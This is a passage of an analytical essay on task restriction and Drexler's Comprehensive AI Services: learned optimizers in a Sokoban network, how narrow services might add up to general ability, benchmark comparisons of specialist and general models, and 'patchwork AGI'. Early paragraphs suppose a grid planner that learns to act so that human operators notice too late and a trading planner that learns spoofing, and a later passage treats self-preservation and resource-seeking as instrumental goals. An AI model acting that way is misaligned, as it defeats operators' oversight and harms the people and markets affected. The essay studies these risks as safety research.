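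If this network had learned to push boxes into corners instead of onto targets, it would plan skilfully for the wrong goal, and the result would be unsolved puzzles. Its pacing, which nobody intended, also consisted only of moves within the game. Taufeeque and colleagues could not interpret 21 of its 96 channels, so they have not shown that it contains nothing else, but its training did not reward it for representing anything outside the board. This fits the theorems about world models, which require an agent to know only what its tasks test.

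A planner for a power grid would also have a single subject, but its options might include shutting down generators and cutting off customers. If it trained in a simulator where a steady grid frequency always coincided with customers having power, it might learn to optimize only the frequency, and then black out a town because that was the quickest way to steady it. This would require no knowledge of anything but the grid, and a more powerful search would make the planner better at finding such solutions.

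If the training data included cases where the grid's human operators overrode the system, the planner could score better by predicting when they would step in. It might then favour actions that they would notice too late. Training in a simulator without operators would make it less likely to learn this, but would also prepare it less well for working with them.

Trading in a financial market means predicting what people will do. A trader can push up a price by placing large buy orders and cancelling them before anyone accepts, a form of manipulation known as spoofing. A planner trained only on one market's orders and prices, with profit as its reward, could learn to deceive people this way by searching for sequences of orders that change what other traders do.

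The box planner is harmless because its actions and predictions concern only boxes. Having a single subject is not enough to make a planner safe, since the grid and market planners have one too. A developer relying on this kind of confinement would have to ask what a service's actions can affect and what it must predict to choose them well. The answers would be reassuring for a program that solves puzzles or proposes protein structures for people to check, but not for one that directly controls equipment or makes trades.

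The confinement also depends on training from scratch. The Sokoban network started with random weights and saw only Sokoban. A grid planner adapted from a language model would start with some knowledge of control rooms, operators and computer networks. Its search might be able to use that knowledge even if the extra training covered only the grid.

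## How separate services are meant to add up to general ability

The third premise of the case for task restriction is that narrow AI services can together do what a general system does. A fixed set of services could not, because people would always want something that none of them covered. Drexler therefore includes services that develop new services. He treats general intelligence as an open-ended ability to develop new capabilities. A collection of services has this ability if it can produce a system for any task that comes up, even though no single system in it can do everything. In *The Comprehensive AI Services framework*, Drexler (2019) calls this Comprehensive AI Services, with "comprehensive" taking the place of "general" in "artificial general intelligence".

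### How new services appear

To make an AI service, developers choose a problem, set an objective and train a system to meet it. Drexler expects services to take over these steps gradually. Some would ask clients what they want, some would propose designs, and others would build, test, monitor and upgrade the systems. These development services would themselves be made this way. He calls the apparent regress "loopy, not infinite", because a tool for designing networks can help design its own successor.

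A large collection also needs a way to send each job to the right service. Drexler pictures tasks as points in a space, with similar tasks close together, and each service as a tile covering the tasks it can do. Neural networks already represent sentences, images and products as lists of numbers, with similar lists for similar items. A network might learn to represent tasks and services in the same way, and then match a new task to the nearest tile. Searching a large collection this way is practical. Drexler cites a method, used by the retailer Alibaba to recommend products, that finds 100 near neighbours among more than ten million items in milliseconds.

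When no existing service can do a task, developers can take one that comes close and train it further. If none comes close, they can use a metalearning system, which has learned how to train networks for a certain type of task. As a last resort, services that do AI research can look for new network designs, training methods and data. Each of these options covers more tasks than the one before, but takes more time and resources the first time. Drexler suggests the scheme as a subject for experiments. The hard part is probably representing the tasks, because it may be impossible to know how well a service will do an unfamiliar task without trying it.

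### Learning kept apart from performing

Drexler thinks that expecting a generally intelligent machine to learn as it works, as people do, confuses two meanings of intelligence. We call a child intelligent for learning quickly and an expert intelligent for solving hard problems. If a drug stopped the expert from forming new long-term memories, the expert could still solve those problems. AI developers routinely separate the two abilities by training a system and then releasing a version that stays fixed until the next upgrade.

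A service therefore doesn't need to be able to extend its own abilities, because a separate development service can do this using experience from many copies at once. Drexler's example is the self-driving car. When he wrote, Tesla was making about 100,000 cars a year with self-driving hardware. If 100,000 cars each drive for an hour a day, their developer collects more than 11 years of driving every day. The developer can use these data to train and test an improved driver, then send it to the whole fleet. The cost per car is small because it is spread across the fleet, and a car that learned only from its own journeys could not compete.

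But the same reasoning can favour a general model. A developer who trains one model for many jobs can spread the cost over all of them, and the model may learn things from one job that help with another. In-context learning also makes services less separate than they seemed in 2019, because a service frozen after training may still be able to do tasks its developers didn't test.

### Research without a self-improving agent

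Drexler argues that AI can progress quickly without the kind of system described in many accounts of superintelligence, which improves its own design, becomes better at improving it, and soon surpasses everyone. If AI can eventually do any human task, it can do the tasks that make up AI research, such as developing training algorithms, designing chips and writing benchmarks. None of these tasks requires the ability to do everything. As separate services take over more of them, research speeds up and produces better services, which speed up research further.

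This had begun on a small scale by 2019. Automated searches had found network designs that outperformed human ones, but people still had to decide which designs a search could consider.

Drexler argues that automating research does not require a general agent, which removes one reason to build one. He thinks combining every research skill in one agent would make it harder to build but no more useful. His argument does not prove that separate services would do the research as quickly. Whether he is right depends on how much time and information the services lose when they pass work to each other.

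### A factory, from request to production

Drexler describes how services could carry out an engineering project and mentions a chemical plant as a job that draws on several fields. Suppose a company wants a factory to make a new solvent.

First, one service discusses the site, budget and output with the company's managers. Another turns their informal description into a technical specification, asking for more detail where necessary. A service that models what people will approve of predicts that residents would object to a chimney beside the school, a problem nobody had raised.

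Next, several services propose layouts for the tanks, pipes and reactors. Others simulate each layout, score it against the specification and look for flaws. The process repeats until the designs are good enough. A shared library keeps useful parts of the designs for later projects. The managers then receive several plans with different costs, benefits and risks. Drexler prefers this to a single recommendation, because people often cannot reduce what they want to one score.

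Now suppose the best plan uses an unusual alloy, and no service can predict how quickly the solvent will corrode it. The closest existing service predicts corrosion in other alloys. A development service trains a copy of that service on laboratory measurements, tests the copy and adds it to the collection, and the design work continues. This gives the collection an ability that none of its services had before.

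Once the factory is running, separate services control temperatures, schedule deliveries, inspect valves and answer customers, while robots carry out repairs. Data from this factory and similar ones go back to the development services, which test each upgrade before releasing it. A management service coordinates the rest. Drexler thinks it would need little of their specialist knowledge, because managing the factory has limited overlap with the details of chemistry, finance or mechanical engineering.

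### Agents as optional products

Some of the factory's services are agents, such as a repair robot that has to plan and act. In his 2018 talk, Drexler called agents "great" and said the question was what kind to build and for what scope. A self-driving car is an agent, but its job ends when it reaches its destination. The definition of AI services on LessWrong, an online forum, also includes reinforcement-learning agents that work in separate episodes. Drexler rejects the assumption that general ability requires a single agent pursuing broad goals of its own.

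Drexler also argues that an intelligent system need not seek power. The philosopher Nick Bostrom had pointed out that many different goals give an agent reasons to preserve itself and acquire resources, since both would help it reach the goal. Drexler replies that this applies to goals that extend indefinitely into the future. A system that only has to translate the current sentence gains nothing from owning more computers next year. If training also penalises wasted computation, it should tend to remove any planning that does not help translate the sentence.

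This reply assumes that the system has the goal its developers gave it, but Hubinger and colleagues worry that it may not. A service with a bounded task could still learn an objective that extends beyond the task, if pursuing that objective produced good scores in training. A penalty on computation discourages the pursuit of such an objective, which may help, but it does not determine what the objective is.

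### A forecast, a recommendation and a borrowed idea

Drexler called the services model "mostly descriptive, partly prescriptive" on his slides. He predicted that AI development would keep producing systems for particular tasks, and that these would become superhuman at a very wide range of tasks before general agents did. He recommended that developers keep to this pattern because it makes AI easier to test and control. He thought it fortunate that the prediction and the recommendation agree, since people adopt safety measures more readily when these fit what they are already doing. If the prediction is wrong, developers could still follow the recommendation, but they would be giving up general agents while their competitors used them.

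The recommendation allows broad training. Drexler considers it plausible that AI will need open-ended, human-like experience to acquire general learning ability. For example, developers could let an agent explore a simulated world out of curiosity, then apply its skills to bounded jobs. But he says this kind of learning brings particular risks, because it produces systems that can act flexibly among people.

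His report even includes evidence in favour of combining tasks. Google trained one network to translate between 12 pairs of languages. It had no more weights than a network for a single pair, yet its translations were reasonably close in quality to those of the best single-pair networks.

Hubinger and colleagues borrow Drexler's services model for a different purpose, to make learned optimizers less likely. Drexler argues that services can add up to general ability when each is allowed to train on whatever helps it, so his argument gives limited support to the claim that narrowly trained services could do the same.

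### Jobs that do not divide cleanly

The factory suits the services model because engineers have long experience of dividing such projects into parts, but the parts still affect each other. A cheaper recipe for the solvent might raise the risk of fire, which would require more space between the tanks and therefore a larger site. The fire-safety service can work this out on request, but the management service has to identify the recipe change as a reason to make the request. The more such connections a job has, the more information the management service needs about the work of every specialist service.

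It is less obvious how to divide other jobs into separate services. When researchers discussed the report online in 2019, one critic asked how anyone would build a service to predict how disruptive a new technology will be. There are few past cases to learn from, and the next technology may differ from all of them in important ways. A narrow model could easily miss those differences. A general reasoner might notice them, but it could also replace many of the other services. Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher who had summarised the report, replied that he could not say in detail how to build such a service. He saw Drexler's model as an extrapolation from how AI had progressed and how people generally organise work, which suggested that systems would take on increasingly complex tasks in particular domains.

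Drexler replies that the difficulty comes from imagining a general system first and then trying to divide it. In practice, developers start with parts that work and combine them. A self-driving car with a spoken interface, for example, is built by combining components for vision, planning and speech. Companies and research organisations also do things that no individual could, by dividing work among specialists.

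Drexler adds that some networks divide their work without instruction. One translation system has thousands of small networks, called experts, and a component that sends each fragment of a sentence to a few of them. The experts all have the same design, but during training they specialised in different features of language.

Neither comparison fits separately trained services very well. Specialists in a company share a language, a general education and much common sense, so a chemist can notice a legal problem and call a lawyer. The translation system's experts trained together, on one objective, as parts of one large network. That system shows that dividing work can be efficient, but not that parts trained separately would cooperate well.

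### Whether general agents arrive anyway

Richard Ngo, an AI researcher, discussed the services model with Drexler several times before writing *Comments on Comprehensive AI Services* (2019). He thought the ideas were important but doubted many of the conclusions. He broadly agreed that AI services would surpass people in many ways before anyone built a single superhuman system, but he expected the services to converge more than Drexler allowed, into something like one agent with its own goals. If so, the model might describe the first stage of advanced AI correctly but be a poor guide to the later stage, when AI becomes truly dangerous.

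Drexler writes that people will probably build general agents unless someone actively prevents it, because so many want to, and that advanced services would make the agents easier to build. He hopes services will arrive first, so that people can use them to study, monitor and defend against the agents. Drexler thus answers part of Ngo's worry about danger but concedes much of his forecast.

Shah said the forecast could also fail if researchers discovered one algorithm that could learn almost anything efficiently. They could then build a general agent without first accumulating a large collection of services. Shah predicted that someone would, because the agent could offer economic benefits that services had not yet provided. Another participant replied that being general and pursuing goals are separate properties, so developers could train every service with the same algorithm without making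 any of them more like an agent.

In 2018, Drexler called general learning algorithms very plausible, but said that a developer would still have to decide what to train them to do. A powerful learning algorithm therefore doesn't by itself determine whether services or agents get built. That depends largely on which people find more useful.

### The advantages of agents

Gwern Branwen, a writer on AI, has argued that agents will tend to be more useful than tool AIs, which give answers and leave people to act on them. An agent acts for itself, and it can also apply its abilities to its own thinking, for example by deciding which data to learn from or which experiment to run next. In the solvent factory, a tool might recommend a reactor temperature, while an agent could try several, measure the results and choose better ones the next day without waiting for approval.

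Services could do much of this too. One could plan the experiments, another could run them, and a development service could use the results to train a better controller, so a single agent would have no special advantage in self-improvement. The delay while people decide is harder to remove, and Drexler accepts that people will hand over some decisions because of it. His examples are launching defensive missiles and trading in financial markets, where a slow response can mean a loss.

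Drexler expects people to keep control of strategy, where quality matters more than speed. If a system can make an excellent decision, it can also suggest several excellent options and let a person choose. The strategy can include rapid responses that people have approved in advance, as nuclear strategy already does. He thinks senior decision-makers will rarely want to give up this authority.

That seems reasonable for a government or a large company, whose leaders have power to protect. It is less convincing for someone who only wants to get richer. Services can make an existing business more productive, but the owner has to know what to ask for. An agent that looks for profitable opportunities by itself would save the owner that trouble, which could make it very attractive. Drexler recognises the danger, and writes that agents built to maximise money would present "particularly difficult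 problems". His claim that general agents offer no compelling value is therefore most plausible for useful work that someone can specify, and least plausible for open-ended competition.

### One model for thousands of jobs

Drexler's main technical doubt about general systems was whether anyone could train one. In the 2018 talk, he asked what reward would teach a single system organic chemistry, ancient Greek and how to move a tennis-playing robot. He did not think learning everything was one coherent task. In the report, he called it implausible that training one undifferentiated system would be the best way to develop both witty conversation and skilful driving.

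Language models have removed much of this doubt, because next-word prediction rewards knowledge of both chemistry and Greek without anyone having to design a separate reward for each subject. Moving a robot requires other kinds of data, but much of the work people do involves reading and writing.

Drexler also expected efficiency to keep systems narrow. He wrote that an efficient translation system would never plan a route for a vehicle, because abilities it doesn't need take up resources. This may be true of a system optimized only for translation. But customers have been willing to use a model with thousands of abilities they don't need, because it is already available and they can direct it with a few sentences. A separate system for each job would use less computation when it runs, but developers would first have to gather data, train it and test it.

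Reconsidering the report in 2023, Drexler acknowledged that he had imagined specialised systems providing specialised services, whereas a single language model could translate, summarise, write code and answer medical questions. He thought the services model still fitted because general ability had made specialisation easier, and developers were adapting general models to particular jobs with instructions and extra training, which made them better, cheaper and more reliable.

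He made larger concessions about agents. The report had argued that putting every ability into one agent would be more complicated than building a collection of services. He now thought language models had weakened this argument significantly, though not decisively. General agents looked easier to build than he had expected, and he thought people would probably build them. It also worried him that a language model can act as a system with dangerous goals. In his essays of 2025 and 2026, he maintains his central claim that highly capable AI does not have to be an entity with wants of its own.

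Several parts of the 2019 picture have come true. Developers build compound systems, in which a language model might search documents, run code and pass its work to another model for checking. Most jobs people give these systems are bounded, such as fixing a bug or summarising a contract. AI systems also do a growing share of AI research, as Drexler predicted. But general agents that can work on long tasks with little supervision have appeared alongside the services, which is closer to what Ngo and Shah expected.

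The separately trained narrow parts have mostly not appeared. Specialist networks remain important in fields such as protein structure prediction, but many services that look different to users run on the same few general models with different instructions or some extra training. Critics of Drexler's forecast have raised this point against the claim that he foresaw a world of millions of AIs. They argue that millions of copies of one model amount to only a handful of AIs in the sense that matters.

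Drexler defines a service by what it does, so he treats adapting services from one broadly trained model as a change in how developers provide them. But the change is fundamental for task restriction, because a thousand services adapted from the same model could all contain the same learned optimizer.

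## Specialised and general models compared

The fourth premise of the case for task restriction is that narrow services can match a general system in quality and cost. In the toy model, services without search needed between 1.4 and 3.5 times as much training to keep up, but the model's inputs were invented. Researchers have compared real specialist and generalist models in programming contests, science, medicine and computer vision. These comparisons don't test the premise directly, because nearly all the specialists began as general models or learned from the outputs of general models. They still give some idea of how much specialising helps and when it is worthwhile.

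### Programming contests

The International Olympiad in Informatics (IOI) is an annual contest in which school students write programs to solve six problems worth 100 points each. In 2024 OpenAI entered o1-ioi, a specialist version of its general reasoning model o1. OpenAI's *Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models* (2025) describes how the company gave o1 more reinforcement learning on programming problems and designed a procedure for choosing which programs to submit. The model wrote thousands of candidate programs. The procedure grouped those that gave the same outputs on test inputs, ranked the groups and submitted up to 50 programs per problem, the limit for human contestants.

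On Codeforces, a website that hosts programming contests, the general model had a rating of 1673. Extra training raised this to 1807, and adding the full selection procedure raised it to 2214, above 98 per cent of competitors. Most of the specialist's advantage therefore came from the selection procedure. An early version of o3, OpenAI's next general reasoning model, reached 2724 without any hand-designed procedure for programming.

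At the 2024 olympiad, o1-ioi scored 213 points, about the middle of the field. OpenAI later gave o3 the same problems under the same submission limit, and it scored 395.64, above the gold-medal threshold of about 360. On hard problems, o3 often wrote a slow but simple program to check the answers of a faster one. It learned this method on its own, and the method covers part of what OpenAI had built by hand for o1-ioi.

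This comparison favours o3, a later model trained with much more reinforcement learning. Comparing o1 with o1-ioi is fairer because they share a starting point, and specialising clearly helped in that case. But a general model overtook the specialist within months. A developer of specialists has to repeat the work each time a better general model appears, and any estimate of competitiveness should include that cost.

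OpenAI used several general-purpose models at the 2025 International Olympiad in Informatics, rather than training one specially for it. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI's AI system wins a gold medal-level score at the International Olympiad* (2025), the system chose among the models' answers by a simple method, and only five of the 330 human contestants did better. The strongest of the models had recently earned a gold-medal score at the International Mathematical Olympiad, and OpenAI used it for programming without modification. In *Scaling Test-Time Compute to Achieve IOI Gold Medal with Open-Weight Models*, Samadi, Ficek and colleagues (2025) also reached the gold-medal level on the 2025 problems, using gpt-oss-120b, a general model with published weights. They had it write many programs, then grouped and ranked them, much as OpenAI had done for o1-ioi.

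*Post-Training Language Models for Gold-Medal Performance in Coding Competitions* (Ficek, Narenthiran et al., 2026) describes a specialised system that scored 535.4 on the IOI 2026 problems, while the best human contestant scored 498.27. The team fine-tuned Nemotron-3-Ultra, a general model from Nvidia, on solutions written by another general model, GLM-5.2. During the contest, the system worked on each problem in five rounds. In each round it wrote 200 programs, or 1,000 in the last, submitted ten that differed from one another, and used their scores to guide the next batch.

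Ficek and colleagues also measured how well models do with a single attempt at each problem. The table gives some of their results for IOI 2025, the 2025 ICPC finals (a contest for university teams), and LiveCodeBench Pro (a collection of very hard programming problems). These models use only some of their weights for each token (a word or part of a word), and those are the "active weights". The names of the specialist models end in "CC".

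| Model | Type | Active weights | IOI 2025 | ICPC 2025 | LiveCodeBench Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nemotron-3-Nano | General | 3 billion | 21.7% | 16.9% | 17.6% |
| Nemotron-3-Nano-CC | Specialist | 3 billion | 48.5% | 51.0% | 71.6% |
| Nemotron-3-Ultra | General | 55 billion | 45.5% | 54.0% | 72.6% |
| Nemotron-3-Ultra-CC | Specialist | 55 billion | 50.7% | 57.4% | 74.5% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | General | – | 55.3% | 65.8% | 69.5% |
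| GLM-5.2 | General | – | 66.0% | 65.7% | 83.8% |

The small specialist is the best evidence here for narrow services. It roughly matches the general Ultra model while using about one-eighteenth as many weights per token, so it should be much cheaper to run. Specialising helped the large model far less, because it was already good at programming.

However, most of the small specialist's skill comes from general models. Fine-tuning on 1.2 million solutions by DeepSeek-V4-Flash raised its IOI score from 21.7 to 46.7 per cent. Reinforcement learning on programming problems then added less than two points. When Ficek and colleagues applied reinforcement learning directly to the general Nano model, without first fine-tuning on these solutions, its score reached only 24.9 per cent after 30 steps. Without general models, a developer would need another source of worked solutions.

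The specialist in the 2026 result also used a great deal of computing during the contest, on up to 760 of Nvidia's most advanced chips. With a single attempt at the 2025 problems, the version of Ultra trained on GLM-5.2's solutions scored 59.4 per cent, less than GLM-5.2 itself. The IOI 2026 results include no run of GLM-5.2 with the same search procedure, so they do not show whether specialising was necessary to beat the human contestants.

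### Science and medicine

General models have a clearer lead on questions about laboratory results. *Science Edge Evaluation* (Han, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested 28 models on 1,116 questions in chemistry, biology and materials science. Each question comes with evidence, such as a spectrum, a microscope image or a table of measurements, and the answer has to follow from it. The 24 general models averaged 37.3 per cent and the four science specialists 25.0 per cent. The best model, Google's Gemini 4 Argon, scored 54.9 per cent. The best specialist scored 29.0 per cent, more than several of the general models.

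Han and colleagues point out that they did not separate the effect of specialisation from differences in size, training and settings. The specialists also all belong to the Intern family, because few other science models can handle images. The gap between the averages may therefore reflect the resources behind these particular models more than their specialisation. It would be better to compare each Intern model with an unspecialised version that has the same size and amount of training.

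Science training may not help much on this test, and one possible reason is that the most common error was misreading an image, for example by taking the wrong value from a graph. A model trained on more chemistry text can still make this mistake, and practice with street signs or receipts may improve how accurately it reads images as much as practice with spectra.

One of the four specialists, Intern-S1-Pro, is the generalist in another comparison. *Intern-S1-Pro* (2026), a report from Shanghai AI Laboratory, describes a trillion-weight model trained on general material and more than 100 kinds of scientific task. Its developers compared it with a specialist for biological sequences, such as DNA and proteins. Both models learned from the same biological data, although the developers rewrote it in more fluent language for Intern-S1-Pro. Intern-S1-Pro averaged 52.45 across 21 tasks, compared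 with 39.24 for the specialist.

Two of the tasks account for almost half of this difference. On one of them, predicting how brightly a protein glows, Intern-S1-Pro scored 78.14 and the specialist 2.57. The specialist did better on four tasks, including identifying families of RNA, where it scored 63.09 against 34.50. The developers credit their model's larger size and stronger general reasoning, but they did not test the two effects separately. A specialist with a trillion weights might have scored as well as Intern-S1-Pro, or it might have memorised the data and done worse.

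Intern-S1-Pro in turn beats more general models on tasks that use unfamiliar kinds of data. On the same biological tasks, Gemini 3 Pro scored 12.0 and GPT-5.2 scored 10.2, so training on such data made a large difference. On questions about microscope images, however, Gemini 3 Pro scored 69.0 and Intern-S1-Pro 63.3. The benefit of scientific training seems to depend on how much a task resembles what a general model has already seen. Ordinary pretraining includes many pictures and much scientific prose, but probably few exercises in predicting a protein's properties from its sequence.

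In medicine the evidence is less one-sided. Han and colleagues cite a study in which leading general models outperformed specialised clinical ones. But on CareMedEval, which tests whether models can critically assess medical papers, most differences between general and biomedical models were not statistically significant. That test therefore does not establish a reliable advantage for either kind, though a test with few questions can miss a real difference.

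### How tasks help and hinder one another

Training on one task can improve performance on another, which researchers call transfer. The parity puzzles described earlier are a simple example, since networks learned the hard combined version only when they also trained on easier ones. OpenAI's use of one model for both mathematics and programming suggests transfer on a larger scale, because both tasks require planning a long argument and checking it for mistakes. But the model had probably trained on programming too, so its success at programming does not show how much it learned from mathematics.

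Language is perhaps the most important skill that tasks share. A service that reviews contracts has to understand ordinary words, follow a customer's instructions and recognise that "the shipment" and "the goods" may be the same thing. Every separately trained language service would have to learn all this again, while a general model learns it once. The same is true of search in the toy model.

Tasks can also interfere with one another. Intern-S1-Pro's developers found that mixing scientific records with ordinary text could make a model worse, an effect called negative transfer. A database entry about a molecule has a rigid structure, and correct answers are often a single number, while ordinary text is varied and wordy. The developers turned the records into sentences, varied the wording of the instructions, and generated worked reasoning for the short answers. They also put different instructions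 before the scientific and general examples so that the model could learn to treat them differently. They report that these measures reduced the conflict. A separate scientific model would have avoided the conflict but lost any benefit from the general text.

A larger model can handle more tasks before they interfere with each other. *Intern-S1-Pro* cites a translation model for hundreds of language pairs that was 90 times the size of a model for one pair. It may still have fewer weights than hundreds of single-pair models combined. The general model saves on storage and training, but a customer who needs only one pair would prefer to run the small model.

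Broad training can help a model in some ways and hurt it in others, depending on which tasks are added. Adding French to a system that translates Spanish will probably help, because the languages are similar. Adding protein records may not help, and could use up capacity that the model needs for Spanish. A developer could therefore group tasks that help one another and separate those that interfere, which would produce fewer and broader services than task restriction calls for.

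### Where specialising works best

Fine-tuning adds specialist material only at the end of training. In specialized pretraining, developers also mix it into the general text in small proportions during pretraining, repeating it many times, and then fine-tune on it as usual. Researchers tested this on a 1-billion-weight model, using separate collections of chemistry texts, music notation and mathematical proofs. Each collection contained about 300 million tokens and made up at most 5 per cent of the 200 billion pretraining tokens.

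After fine-tuning, the specially pretrained models predicted new text from their field better than models pretrained only on general text. Their error was lower by 2.0 per cent for music, 1.5 per cent for proofs and 0.8 per cent for chemistry. These reductions are small, but tripling a model's size also reduces the error only slightly. On proofs, the 1-billion-weight specialist had a lower error than a 3-billion-weight model without the special pretraining. On music it closed 81 per cent of the gap between the two sizes, and on chemistry 23 per cent. The method helps most when general text contains little that resembles the field, and chemistry is common on the web, so the general models had already learned much of it.

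The timing matters because specialist data is scarce. A model that sees the few specialist documents only in fine-tuning sees them repeatedly and starts to memorise them, and its error on new documents began to rise after about five passes. When the specialist documents were mixed with general text in pretraining, a model could see them more than 30 times and still memorise less during fine-tuning than a model that was new to them. This did not work in longer training runs with the smallest collection tested, which had 3 million tokens, because even a tiny share of repeated documents led to memorisation.

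This result favours specialised models but counts against task restriction, because at least 95 per cent of these models' training text was general, and that text helped keep them from memorising the rest. A model trained only on 300 million tokens of proofs would not have had this protection.

A model can also be specialised for one place, such as the building where a robot always works. In *Multimodality as Supervision*, Singh, Garjani and colleagues (2026) trained vision models on data from a single place, such as a house. Each model learned by predicting one kind of measurement from another, such as distances from a colour photograph. They then taught it a task, such as labelling objects, using a small set of examples from other buildings, and tested it in the original place.

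With only ordinary sensor data, this training closed almost half the performance gap between a model with no pretraining and one trained on labelled images of the building. That is impressive for a model that had seen only one building, but it was worse than DINOv2, a general model trained on a huge collection of images. Singh and colleagues then also trained the model to predict the outputs of general vision models. In that building, the resulting specialist outperformed DINOv2 and every general model it had learned from. The sensor-only version, which did worse than DINOv2, is one of the few specialists in these comparisons that did not start from a general model.

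Scientific prediction provides the best examples of success without general training. AlphaFold learned to predict protein structures from records of known proteins, and weather models such as GraphCast learned from decades of past weather. Neither needed prior training on general text such as novels or websites. A chatbot can run these programs and explain the results, but the programs produce the structures and forecasts.

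These fields have features that most jobs, including contract review and customer service, lack. Scientists had spent decades collecting accurate records in a consistent format, a developer can check each prediction against a measurement, and the programs take in numbers or sequences instead of instructions in ordinary language. Where these conditions hold, narrow training from scratch can produce excellent systems, and a developer may give up little by choosing it.

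### Training costs and serving costs

Training a specialised model from scratch usually costs more than adapting an existing model, but the specialised model can be smaller and so cost less to run. Which option is cheaper overall depends on how much the model is used.

By a common rule of thumb, training takes about six calculations per weight for each token, and running a model takes about two. Pretraining a model with 1 billion weights on 200 billion tokens therefore takes about 1.2 × 10²¹ calculations. Fine-tuning an existing model with 3 billion weights instead takes very little computation by comparison. But the smaller model has 2 billion fewer weights, so it saves about 4 billion calculations on every token it processes. Dividing the pretraining calculations by this saving gives a break-even point of 300 billion tokens. The researchers who tested the method estimated a higher figure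 of about 1 trillion.

A service that handles a million requests a day, of 1,000 tokens each, would process a trillion tokens in 1,000 days, or a little under three years. By then its developer might well want to replace the model, given how quickly o3 overtook o1-ioi. A service with 10,000 requests a day would need more than 270 years. Specialized pretraining therefore makes financial sense for a few very popular services, but in a world of many narrow services, many would never recover their training costs.

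The calculation treats the general model as free because someone else has already trained it. If developers gave up general models entirely, the comparison would have to include the cost of training one. Training the 3-billion-weight model on the same amount of text costs as much as training three of the smaller specialists. For one or two services, specialists would therefore be cheaper from the start. From the fourth service onwards, training one larger model and adapting it would cost less, although it would still cost more to run.

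*Small Language Models are the Future of Agentic AI* (2025), a position paper from Nvidia, argues that small models are good enough for most of what AI agents do. An agent built on a language model may call it hundreds of times to complete one job, and many of these calls are simple and repetitive, such as extracting a date from an email or writing a command in a fixed format. The paper estimates that a model with 7 billion weights costs 10 to 30 times less to serve than one with 70 to 175 billion. Adapting the small model to a task takes a few hours on one graphics chip, or less than an hour on several.

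The paper also describes how a company could move some of its agent's work from a general model to small specialised ones. The company would record the agent's calls to the general model, remove private information, and group the calls by similar task. It would then fine-tune a small model for each group on the recorded answers, typically using between 10,000 and 100,000 examples. It could keep a large model for open-ended conversation and difficult reasoning.

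One objection is that a larger model of the same generation understands language better, so it should do better on any language task, however narrow. The paper replies that fine-tuning can make up the difference, that a small model can spend longer on each answer for the same compute, and that agents already break hard problems into easy steps. Ficek and colleagues' small programming model supports the first reply. The last reply assumes that something else has divided the problem correctly, which may be the hardest part.

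Another objection is that specialised models may leave hardware idle. Many customers with different needs can share a general model, so its chips stay busy, while a specialised model may go hours without a request. Suppose a small specialised model costs a tenth as much per request as a general one when both are fully busy. If the general model's chips are in use half the time and the small model's only 5 per cent of the time, the two cost the same per request. The paper accepts that the outcome depends on the case. Companies can reduce the problem by running several small models on the same chips.

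General models also now need less computation to run than their size suggests. Intern-S1-Pro uses only about 22 billion of its trillion weights for each token. The rest still take up memory but add no calculations. This reduces the waste that Drexler expected from unneeded abilities, and with it the advantage of a specialist, especially when many customers share the memory.

The paper on small models offers little support for task restriction in its original sense. Its small models are general language models trained for their jobs on the answers of larger ones. They therefore carry the same risks as other services adapted from broadly trained models. The savings come from using less computing for easy work, not from narrow training.

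### The missing experiment

None of these studies compares a general model with a full set of narrow systems trained from scratch at the same total cost, which is the comparison needed to test the fourth premise. This would be expensive at the scale of current language models, but researchers could start with much smaller ones.

Suppose an experimenter trains models for 20 jobs, including translation, programming, contract review and predicting the properties of chemicals, in three ways that each use the same total computation. The first is to train one general model on the data for all the jobs. The second is to train 20 separate models from random weights, each on the data for its own job, dividing the computation among them in whatever way works best. The third is to train a smaller general model and adapt a copy of it to each job. The performance gap between the separately trained models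 and the adapted ones would show how much today's specialised models benefit from their general training.

The results would depend on what counts as data for a job. A contract-review model trained only on contracts may never learn to understand a customer's question, but a model also trained on novels and news is no longer narrow. To measure how much breadth each job needs, the experimenter could train several versions of each model, with general text making up from none to half of the training data. A developer might find that chemistry needs no general text, contract review needs a little, and customer service needs almost all of it.

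The experiment should also include jobs that no single service covers. For example, checking whether a solvent from a German supplier meets the purity requirements in a company's contract involves translation, chemistry and law. If three services each do their part correctly 90 per cent of the time and their errors are independent, the whole answer is right only 73 per cent of the time. A general model might do slightly worse on each part but detect a mistranslated chemical name because it makes no sense. However, separate services could check one another's work.

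Han and colleagues' results show why single-task scores are not enough. Their 28 models averaged 38.6 per cent on questions within one discipline and 32.0 per cent on questions that crossed disciplines. These averages combine general and specialist models, and even the specialists covered all three sciences, so the averages do not show how separate chemistry and biology services would perform together. The cross-disciplinary questions may also have been harder for other reasons.

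To coordinate the services, a fixed program could pass each result to the next service, or a trained orchestrator could plan the work. The experimenter should test both and count the resources the orchestrator uses as part of the budget. If only a general language model could coordinate the services well enough, the narrow system would depend on the kind of model it was supposed to replace.

The comparison should also limit the computing used after training. A small specialist could make ten attempts in the time a large model takes to make one, and Ficek and colleagues' results show how much repeated attempts can improve performance. Repeating the experiment with several budgets would show whether the gap grows or shrinks as models get larger. A penalty that is small at one size would still concern a developer if it doubled with each new generation of models.

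Even a perfect comparison of quality and cost would not show whether restricting tasks makes learned optimizers less likely. To test this, the experimenter could look for learned planning in all three sets of models, using the kinds of probes and edits that worked on the Sokoban network. The experiment would then measure how narrow training affects both competitiveness and learned optimizers in the same models.

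## Whether safe parts make a safe whole

The fifth premise of the case for task restriction is that combining narrow services does not bring back the danger that narrow training removed. The safety of each service does not guarantee this, because a system can search even if none of its parts do. Suppose a table only stores a value for every position in a simple board game. A short program that looks up the position after each legal move and plays the move with the highest value is searching, though only one move ahead. A programmer wrote that search, but the worry about AI services is that search, or something equally harmful, could appear without anyone writing it.

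### General ability from a patchwork

Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues argue in *Distributional AGI Safety* (2025) that artificial general intelligence, a system that can do any task people routinely do, may first appear as "patchwork AGI", a network of agents that are not individually general. They cite Drexler's services model as a precedent. Drexler sees such a system as a safer alternative to a general agent, but they think it needs safeguards of its own.

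In one example, four agents produce a financial report. Agent A, the orchestrator, asks agent B to search for market news and company filings. Agent C extracts figures such as revenue and net income from the filings. Agent D, which can run code, uses the figures and the news to analyse trends, and agent A combines everything into a summary. None of the four could produce the report alone, so a developer who tested them one at a time would conclude that no agent in the collection could do financial analysis.

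Tomašev and colleagues think general ability could build up gradually in such a network or appear suddenly, for example when someone introduces an orchestrator that is better at dividing tasks and choosing tools. In the sudden case, the services themselves would not have changed, so retesting them would not detect the network's new ability. A network might not need a central orchestrator if its agents could find one another and trade skills.

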